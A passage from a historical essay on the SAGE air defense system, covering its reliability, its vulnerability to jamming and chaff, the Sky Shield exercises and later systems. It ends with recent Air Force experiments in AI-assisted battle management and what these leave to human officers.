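The Air Force got better at installing the system. Wong recalled that it took 70 programmers to get the first center running, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, and 40 for the next one, at Stewart in New York. Later centers needed only 15, and a new one opened about every two months until 1961. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense decided to start shutting centers down because of Soviet missiles, not technical trouble at the sites. The Soviet Union had invested in missiles instead of a large bomber fleet. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its centers were easy targets for them.

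### When the computer failed

The computers were probably the most dependable part of SAGE. Edwards said a center was without a working computer for between one and ten hours a year, when other computers of the time could be down for weeks. Wong had heard a figure of 98 percent reliability, which would mean about 175 hours of downtime a year.

Both numbers could be right if they describe different things. Earnest guessed that a single machine ran for a couple of days between failures. Suppose it ran for 48 hours and then took one hour to repair. It would be out of action about 2 percent of the time, which fits Wong's figure. Each center had two machines, and if they failed independently, both would be down together for

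0.02 × 0.02 × 8,766 hours ≈ 3.5 hours a year

which fits Edwards's. Wong did say that his figure was for the whole system, though, so he may simply have remembered a lower number. Independence is also a generous assumption, because the two machines stood in the same building and ran the same program.

Technicians tested vacuum tubes under deliberately poor conditions so that weak ones would fail during maintenance rather than during an air battle. They once found a dead tube that the diagnostic programs had never detected. Engineers traced the circuit and found that an earlier redesign had disconnected the tube.

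Earnest recalled that someone generally had to start the switch to the standby computer by hand. If both computers failed, the neighboring centers extended their coverage over the failed center's sector. With four neighbors and 200 tracks, for example, each neighbor would take on 50 more. This arrangement was reasonable for one breakdown on a quiet day, but in a war the neighboring centers might already have been at capacity or destroyed.

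The crew of the failed center could do very little. Plotters in 1950 had needed only a headset and a grease pencil, but a SAGE console showed only what the computer had written on its drums. The Air Force therefore had to put its manual fallback elsewhere. In 1962 it planned command posts at selected radar stations, where crews would direct fighters by hand, as in the WHIPSTOCK exercise twelve years earlier, if Soviet missiles destroyed the direction center before the bombers arrived.

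### Jamming and chaff

A bomber crew can hide from radar by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, which is jamming, or by dropping chaff, clouds of metal-coated filaments that return echoes of their own. Jamming is effective because of a simple asymmetry. The radar's signal spreads out on its way to the bomber, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's noise travels only one way and falls with the square. The ratio between them is therefore

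jamming ÷ echo ∝ distance²

If an echo just shows through the noise at 20 miles, the noise at 80 miles is 16 times too strong.

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, kept a secret history of its efforts to counter jamming through 1962. NORAD planners expected each Soviet heavy bomber to carry 500 pounds of chaff and 3,000 pounds of jamming equipment.

This was awkward for a system that depended on short digital reports. If noise rose above the detection threshold, the equipment at the radar would report it unless the threshold was raised, which would lose real aircraft. The telephone line, at 1,300 bits a second and perhaps 50 bits per report, could carry only about 310 reports during a 12-second turn of the antenna, so a chaff cloud that produced 1,000 returns would overload it.

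Earnest said that in his first week at Lincoln Laboratory he asked his office-mate, a specialist in radar data, what they did if the enemy jammed the radar. "Well, we shut down," the man told him. Earnest decided that SAGE was a fake, though he stayed for about five years.

The manual system had been no safer from jamming. In October 1956 and January 1957, Strategic Air Command bombers with new jammers and chaff flew through large parts of the network, which had not yet converted to SAGE. They blotted out radars completely and almost stopped controlled interceptions. Leaving the whole job to people would not have solved SAGE's jamming problem.

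The most informative test was Deep River, which ran in one NORAD region in 1961 and 1962. On each of 12 missions, 30 to 40 bombers flew against SAGE and the Army missile command post connected to it. NORAD's evaluators judged how well SAGE kept watch on a moderate-sized force at high altitude:

- Without jamming, it was practically 100 percent effective.
- Moderate jamming on one frequency at a time, together with chaff, impaired it slightly, and chaff was a major contributor.
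- Barrage jamming, which covers a wide band of frequencies at once, impaired it seriously.
- Evasive maneuvers made the results worse with either kind of jamming.

Against the same kind of raid, SAGE went from almost complete success to serious trouble when the jamming changed. This suggests that the failure began with the radar data rather than with the operators or the tracking program. Earnest's claim that jamming or chaff would kill SAGE "in an instant" is too strong for moderate jamming but close to the truth for barrage jamming.

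### Work comes back to people

Jamming meant that people had to take back some of the work at both the radar station and the direction center. NORAD wanted an anti-jamming console at the radar station, where an officer could see the raw radar picture and control all the devices for getting around the noise. The officer had to do this at the station because the direction center normally received only the reports that had passed the threshold. At the direction center, operators had to track by hand whatever the program could no longer follow.

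Operators probably could not have done the second job in a large raid. The computer at McGuire could track 400 aircraft at once. If an operator with a light gun could maintain ten tracks by hand, about what one person could manage on the British naval system, 400 aircraft would have needed 40 operators doing nothing else. SAGE's designers had assigned only a few track monitors to help with exceptions, and under heavy jamming nearly every track would have been an exception. The problem started in the radar, but the division of work was also a weakness.

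The crews also had little practice. Strategic Air Command had been flying monthly jamming exercises for the air defense forces, but it suspended them in February 1958, after a B-47 bomber collided with an F-86 fighter, and did not resume them until October. SAGE went into service during that gap. Even after the exercises resumed, the bombers' equipment matched NORAD's frequencies poorly because it had been designed to jam Soviet radars.

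In March 1959 General Earle Partridge, who commanded NORAD, warned the Air Force chief of staff that with the training then available, air defense could reach no more than half its effectiveness in an emergency. Partridge had a reason to make things sound bad, because he was then supporting a request for 75 jamming aircraft, of which the Air Force gave him 50.

Better equipment came slowly. By the end of 1962, contractors had modified 20 of the 25 FPS-7 search radars due for improvement, but none of the 124 small radars meant to fill gaps at low altitude. The link to the fighters was also vulnerable to jamming, so NORAD wanted directional antennas to get the computer's orders through. The 39 sets would have cost about $23 million, roughly four days' spending on SAGE at the 1962 rate. The Defense Department refused because it had decided not to upgrade SAGE any further.

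### Sky Shield

The largest live tests were the three Sky Shield exercises of September 1960, October 1961 and September 1962. For several hours each time, the US and Canadian governments grounded civil aircraft so that bombers could fly mock raids and jam freely. *This Is Only a Test*, Roger Mola's 2002 article in Smithsonian magazine, is the source of the best-known verdict on SAGE, that if the bombers had been Soviet, the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of them.

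Mola took his results from NORAD's report, most of which the government declassified in 1997. He did not say which exercise the one-quarter figure came from, or whether it covered all the exercises. An Air National Guard page, the 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, gives "about 25%" for the 1961 exercise but cites only "later disclosures," and may well be repeating Mola. The figure therefore has a respectable origin, but it does not establish an interception rate for SAGE in general.

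Mola also gives some of the losses along the way. Nearly half the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar did detect, 40 percent then slipped away by changing their altitude or the size or shape of their formation. If the 40 percent applies equally to the low flights, the share still under observation was

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

or 30 percent, before a single fighter had missed its target. That is already close to a quarter. The high-altitude flights presumably did worse at evading radar, so this doesn't reproduce NORAD's calculation, but it suggests that most of the failure came before anyone had to choose a weapon or guide it.

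In the 1960 exercise, fighters made 730 attempts to engage 310 bombers, and missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, so a shortage of attempts doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Many of these may have been against the same bombers, the ones radar could detect.

The low flights went undetected because of a gap in radar coverage, the same gap that had worried Valley's committee in 1950. NORAD counted anything under 5,000 feet as low and admitted that a real enemy would fly lower. A radar near the ground can detect an aircraft flying at 5,000 feet up to 87 nautical miles away, but at 500 feet the range drops to 27.

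Losing a formation when it changed shape was at least partly a tracking problem. It was an old problem, since the Cape Cod programmers had already had trouble with split formations.

Chaff caused the clearest failure of the computer's share of the work. SAGE tracked less than a third of the mileage that aircraft flew within radar coverage. On average, it therefore tracked a bomber crossing 300 miles of coverage for under 100 miles, or about 12 minutes at 480 knots. Twelve unbroken minutes could be enough for a fighter already nearby to intercept the bomber, but several short stretches would not be. Chaff forced crews back to manual tracking, and they did not find the bombers again until the bombers were well past the point where they could release their bombs.

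In Sky Shield, NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming but had more trouble with chaff, the metal strips. This is hard to reconcile with Deep River, where chaff and moderate jamming did only slight harm. The most likely explanation is that the raids differed. Deep River involved a few dozen aircraft flying at high altitude through one region, while Sky Shield involved hundreds at all altitudes across the continent.

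General Laurence Kuter, who had succeeded Partridge, refused to give a score. He said that the bombers had presented themselves as targets so that crews could practice, and that safety rules and the lack of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many of the results. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right. Safety rules would have held back the defending fighters, but leaving out nuclear damage helped the defense, which kept all its radars and computers to the end.

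Grounding the airliners also removed most of the identification problem. Almost everything in the air was either a friendly aircraft or a "faker," so the exercises could not show how well operators would have picked out bombers among ordinary traffic. Some bomber crews strayed from their assigned routes, and NORAD had to send up reserve fighters to identify them.

The later bombers were faster and better equipped to hide than those in WHIPSTOCK in 1950, so comparing the quarter with WHIPSTOCK's 33 percent is not a fair test of whether the computer made a difference. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, examines the same exercises from the attackers' side and finds that they also exposed weaknesses in the bombers' tactics. Strategic Air Command replaced high-altitude formations with single aircraft flying low, and canceled designs for new high-altitude bombers. Its planners evidently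 thought that a modern air defense could stop bombers that flew high and together. This fits the Deep River result, although the planners were worried about Soviet defenses rather than SAGE.

### The critics

Edwards argued in his 1996 book *The Closed World* that SAGE "would not have worked" in a war. As Volmar quotes him, he reasoned that an enemy could easily jam it, that testers had fudged the results to hide its flaws, and that its control centers would have been among the first targets.

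NORAD's records support his claim about jamming but give little support to his claim that tests were fudged. Officials kept the Sky Shield results from the public for decades, but NORAD wrote bluntly about failure in its internal records. That is some evidence against the idea that the people running the tests were fooling themselves, though other tests may have been less honest.

Earnest also said that MIT had recommended putting the centers' computers underground, but Pentagon accountants chose concrete blockhouses to save money. Engineers designed the buildings for a blast pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, which a one-megaton bomb bursting in the air produces about four miles away. Smithsonian magazine therefore greatly overstates their strength when it describes them as proof against anything but a direct nuclear hit. Many centers also stood on Strategic Air Command bases, which Soviet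 planners would have wanted to hit first. Existing land, housing and guards would have been reason enough to choose those bases, though Earnest said the Air Defense Command picked them for their excellent officers' clubs.

He called SAGE "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem." His most serious charge was that nobody had ever specified how well it must stop bombers, although engineers had requirements for the equipment.

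He said that a fault on two telephone lines could raise a Bomarc missile to its firing position, but his word is the only evidence for his account. He said he had published the analysis as "Inadvertent Erection of the IM-99A," a title specific enough to search for. He also said that a missile then rose in suburban Washington, but the nearest Bomarc squadrons were in New Jersey and southeastern Virginia, each more than a hundred miles away, so he seems to have had at least the place wrong. The story is plausible, and the fault he described was in the equipment between the computer and the missile, where no operator could have caught it in time.

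Edwards pointed out in 1998 that even good air defense might not have been good enough. The best rate he knew of was in the Battle of Britain, when defenders shot down about 10 percent of attackers. In a nuclear war, half a dozen bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. NORAD estimated in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union could put about 200 bombers over North America in a first attack. At the Sky Shield rate, 150 or more would have got through. Defenders would have had to stop 97 percent to let only six through. No division of work between operators and computers could have achieved that against bombers the radars couldn't detect.

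### The defenders

People who defended SAGE mostly praised its influence on engineering and computing rather than its performance as an air defense system. The historian Thomas Hughes, in *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), expected critics to stress its inadequacy against bombers and missiles, and supporters to stress that it became "a learning experience of surpassing influence." He compared it to the Erie Canal, which had trained a generation of American engineers. Jacobs credited SAGE with a military first, but that does not show how well it could intercept aircraft. In a mock-biblical foreword to a 1975 history of Whirlwind, Everett, by then president of MITRE, wrote that Whirlwind begat SAGE and that SAGE, by way of Lincoln Laboratory, begat MITRE. Wong told the 1998 audience that people in the computer industry had said for years, "It was first done in SAGE."

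All of this can be true even if SAGE would have let most of the bombers through. Edwards himself agreed that SAGE had "worked" as industrial policy and as reassurance for a frightened public.

Volmar thinks the two sides have more in common than they seem to. Both Edwards and Hughes drew on the history of the project by Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith, who wrote much of it for MITRE and were close to the engineers. Volmar admires Redmond and Smith's detail but objects that the benefits they list, such as trained programmers and a new industry, came to light only afterward. The Air Force had not paid for SAGE to get those benefits, and they don't settle whether the system did its intended job, at a reasonable cost or at any cost.

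His own explanation draws on the garbage-can model from organizational sociology. In this model, problems and solutions arise separately, each with its own supporters, and get attached to each other when a decision is due, whereas we usually assume that an organization notices a problem and then looks for a solution. SAGE joined Forrester's fast computer, which was losing its Navy sponsor, to the Air Force's problem of a public alarmed by the Soviet bomb. On this view, the Air Force never fixed a standard of performance because it had no single aim. Each of its offices could act sensibly while the program as a whole failed to provide a defense against nuclear war.

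This accounts well for what Earnest noticed from the inside, that an enormous project had no performance requirement. It also explains how the government could keep building centers while closing others. It doesn't show that SAGE was bound to perform badly, because an organization can find a good solution by accident. Deep River suggests that the Air Force had one for high-flying bombers without jammers.

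### Twenty-five years without an attack

Earnest conceded that SAGE "worked fine in peacetime." Every day SAGE checked about 600 civilian flights approaching the continent against their flight plans, and a fighter went up to look at any that the operators could not identify. The computer and the identification operators did this work around the clock for years.

Peacetime traffic could test SAGE for only one kind of mistake, the false alarm. With 600 flights a day, a system that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would produce six false alarms daily, and the people running it would soon notice and correct the problem. But if the system would overlook half of all low-flying bombers, there would be no evidence of this until bombers came. Peacetime traffic also didn't drop chaff, fly low to avoid radar or copy an airliner's route. Officers never had to commit weapons against a real mass raid,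 so there is less evidence about the judgement that SAGE's designers carefully left to people than about any other part of the system.

The absence of an attack does not show that SAGE deterred one. According to Volmar, Soviet planners chose not to build a large bomber fleet because long-range bombers were expensive and the Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States.

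## Air battle management after SAGE, 1962 to 2026

In 1961 the Air Force adopted Back-Up Interceptor Control (BUIC), a cheaper fallback for SAGE than the underground centers it had canceled. BUIC put small control centers at radar stations away from the likely targets. The 1968 textbook from Keesler Technical Training Center describes three phases. BUIC I had 27 centers where crews did everything by hand. BUIC II put computers in 13 centers, and in 1968 the Air Force was replacing it with the more capable BUIC III.

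### Ten consoles instead of a hundred

A BUIC III center had ten display consoles, or eleven if it also directed Army missiles, while Casteel remembered about 100 in a SAGE center. The BUIC III consoles were identical. Staff used punched cards to set each console's job in the program and laid a sheet of switch labels over its controls. The Senior Director, the air surveillance officer and at least one surveillance operator each always had a console, so a ten-console center could assign the other seven as needed. Up to six of those could go to Weapons Directors, which left one for identifying aircraft or for more surveillance.

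With so few seats, people had to combine jobs that SAGE had kept apart. The surveillance operators started and dropped tracks, monitored the computer's tracking and asked for altitudes. Their supervisor also dealt with jamming, checked the incoming radar data and oversaw the staff who entered data by hand. The weapons team had no Intercept Directors, so a Weapons Director seems to have both chosen the weapon and supervised the interception.

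The BUIC III computer did some work that would otherwise have fallen to this small crew:

- It asked the height finders for altitudes until it had covered every available track.
- It gave a Weapons Director information, on request, about the fighters and Bomarc missiles he might commit.
- It selected tracks to send to Army command posts that took them automatically, and ranked them if there were too many to send.
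- It tracked jamming aircraft by direction alone, which the textbook calls passive tracking.

A jammed radar may be unable to measure the distance to the jammer, but it can still measure the direction of the noise. If two radars 100 miles apart both detect noise at 60 degrees to the line between them, the jammer and the radars form an equilateral triangle, so the jammer is 100 miles from each. Locating jammers this way gets harder when there are more of them. If each radar detects ten jammers, the two sets of bearings can cross at up to 100 points, and only ten of those are aircraft. This is probably one reason surveillance operators had to monitor the passive tracking.

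People still started the tracks, identified them and chose the weapon. The textbook's example of an operator's judgement is the choice between a Bomarc missile and a piloted fighter. A clerk still updated the old plotting board by hand.

A BUIC center had less capacity than a direction center, and up to three of them stood in for one, so the drop from 100 consoles to ten doesn't mean that each operator did ten times as much. BUIC centers also spent most of their time on standby. While the direction center was working, the BUIC computer kept its own copy of the tracks current, but the crew did not start tracks, identify live ones or commit weapons. Crews presumably depended on exercises to practice these tasks.

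### Licklider at ARPA

In June 1961 the Pentagon told its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to work on command and control, the direction of forces in general. A study for the agency that November found that people commonly overrated what computers could do for commanders, and that a commander's staff would still have to do most of the information processing. ARPA set up the Information Processing Techniques Office for the work, and Licklider became its first director in 1962.

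Licklider turned the office toward interactive computing, especially time-sharing, which the study had not mentioned. Eight of the first nine organizations he funded in 1963 had work related to time-sharing. In April 1963 he wrote to the researchers as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network" and described how a psychologist might use it from a console. He told them that the military greatly needed solutions to many of the problems they would meet, but he didn't explain why a commander needed a shared computer.

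Time-sharing was an odd choice for Licklider, who admired the displays at Lincoln Laboratory, because the first time-sharing systems could not support graphics well. Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a shared computer at RAND's offshoot, the System Development Corporation. Engelbart called the first year very unproductive. Licklider seems to have accepted such drawbacks because he wanted the network of thinking centers he had been proposing since 1957. He left ARPA in 1964.

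### Fewer centers, more systems

The Joint Surveillance System replaced SAGE in 1983, using radars that the Air Force shared with the Federal Aviation Administration. Its computer, the FYQ-93, had solid-state circuits. According to FortWiki, an online reference on military sites, this greatly reduced the space, power and manpower a center needed. Centers probably needed fewer maintenance staff in part because technicians no longer had to test and replace thousands of vacuum tubes. Operators had a keyboard and a trackball.

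People still helped decide which aircraft mattered. *Strategic Air Defense Processors*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the tracks that a center had to report to higher command. These included unknown and hostile tracks, and any track that someone believed might be a threat, whatever its label. The crew could therefore report a suspicious aircraft even if it had been misidentified, such as a bomber that had passed as an airliner.

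The next system, Battle Control System-Fixed, entered service in 2006. FortWiki's *Battle Control System-Fixed* lists five operations centers for 2007: two in the contiguous United States and one each in Canada, Alaska and Hawaii. SAGE had needed 22 direction centers.

The new system gave its operators a different kind of clerical work. Bedard's *'Every single advantage'* reports that at the Alaskan center, nearly every system added in the two decades after 2001 came with its own hardware, keyboard and mouse. Operators had to check several of these systems and combine the information themselves. In December 2024 NORAD finished a $13.1 million project that let them use all the systems from one keyboard, screen and mouse, though they still had to switch between systems.

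Aspelund's *176th Wing integral to NORAD air sovereignty* describes how the work was divided in Alaska in February 2023, when four Russian aircraft entered the zone where NORAD identifies approaching traffic. By then the center's equipment combined radar data with information from air traffic control and other military units. Three technicians detected and tracked the aircraft on their scopes, and identified them with help from the weapons and battle management teams and another operations center. NORAD's leaders decided to intercept. A senior director, a weapons director and a technician then cleared the airspace with the Federal Aviation Administration, checked the radio frequencies and controlled the fighters.

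A SAGE crew would have recognized most of these jobs. The decision to send fighters had moved to a higher level than in the Air Force's film about SAGE, where a Weapons Director made it. But the film showed a war, and the Russian flight took place in peacetime, so the difference may have little to do with the equipment.

In October 2023 the Air Force began installing another replacement, Cloud-Based Command and Control. The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month* says it can handle more than 750 radar feeds in a single interface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it uses artificial intelligence to help staff monitor more information. Every NORAD air defense sector had received it by September 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024), but the Alaskan center was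 still using Battle Control System-Fixed in early 2025.

### Software that suggests the weapon

In SAGE, officers chose the weapon and the computer calculated its course. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that also recommends the weapon. Its planners divide command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The tests are two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of military programmers write the software. Air battle managers, who do the work of SAGE's weapons staff, try it in simulated battles in Las Vegas.

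The first DASH, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through similar ones with the new software. The software cut the average decision time to about a seventh and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as that of humans.

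The order of the runs may make the software look more effective than it was, because the crews had practiced on the first scenario before they got the software. RAND's crews in the 1950s had improved a great deal without any new equipment.

The second DASH, in July 2025, tested software that helped choose a weapon for each target, a decision SAGE had reserved for its Weapons Directors. The software gave a battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did.

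Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, too many for a person to review. That is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per solution. In practice, the battle manager has to trust the tool's ranking and look only at the top of the list. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, though a single correction would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of every 300 options are invalid, which does little harm unless they are ranked near the top.

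In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gives the example of a bad option in which the software chooses a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather is cloudy. He thought that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options. He also said the software took about 8 seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster, but his figure may include the time people took to read the recommendations.

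Cornfield's program had already chosen weapons from four candidates in the 1950s. The DASH software had a much wider choice, including Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Several battle managers said this range was hard for them too, because their training had mostly covered Air Force equipment.

### Ninety-seven percent

The best-known result comes from the third DASH, in September 2025, in which people and software each produced full courses of action. For a bomber attack, for example, this meant choosing a route and arranging refueling, reconnaissance and other support. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid." The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard. Henley does not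 define "viable" or "tactically valid," or say who judged the plans.

Ohlund qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each weapon worked, and people often forgot or misremembered their contents. The software had the advantage in this kind of memory, which the Fitts list had counted as a human strength.

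The company with the best tool had also prepared the data by adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written parts into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute does not include that work. The comparison also sets the 97 percent scored by the best of several tools against the 48 percent for people in general. A fairer comparison would use the average tool or the best crew.

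The simulation could not fully represent weather, which may also have helped the software. Staff introduced some weather effects by hand, such as an airfield closing, but the software probably had fewer chances to make the kind of mistake Claude had described. The two percentages compare software with people, so they don't measure how good the plans were when a battle manager used the software and corrected its output. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

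Even with these reservations, the gap is large. The third DASH is decent evidence that software can plan faster than people, and better than people working outside their specialty, but it is weaker evidence about an experienced crew with familiar weapons. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out.

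In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, describes the sequence:

1. The first tool recommends what actions a crew could take against a target.
2. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that suit each action.
3. The third adds the support that each choice needs while it is under way.

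Different companies could supply the three tools, and an Air Force program passed data between them. A chain like this can accumulate errors. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. His team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way but the early trends resembled the previous results.

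The most recent DASH, which the Air Force reported in September 2026, used a mixed crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel under a Space Force leader. The scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the battle. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says the program measured runs in real time, both with and without the software, but gives no scores.

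### What is left for the officer

If the Air Force puts these tools into service, software will come up with the options and people will evaluate them, as in MASH. A SAGE Weapons Director in 1958 came up with the choice himself, using a map, a list of available weapons and the computer's calculations. Ohlund compared the MASH software's job to that of a staff officer who prepares options for a general. He pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation anyway.

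Authority was also the main reason SAGE left weapons decisions to people, and that part of the division has not changed. But approving a plan is a different skill from making one. An officer who rarely makes plans may get worse at noticing bad ones, and a crew that receives 300 options every three minutes has little time to check them. The DASH experiments have mostly measured how fast and how well the software makes plans. A useful next test would put bad plans at the top of the list and count how many the battle managers catch.

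In mathematics, AI has taken over more of the work Licklider reserved for people. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reported that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. In 1960 Licklider had expected people to set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Here people supplied the conjecture and Pagano directed the agents, but the agents probably formed many of the smaller hypotheses themselves, because finding a proof usually involves guessing which intermediate statements are true and useful.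 The computer also took over part of the judging, since it could check whether the main theorems were correct, though not whether they were worth proving. Air battle managers have no such checker for their plans, so a person still has to judge whether a plan is good.
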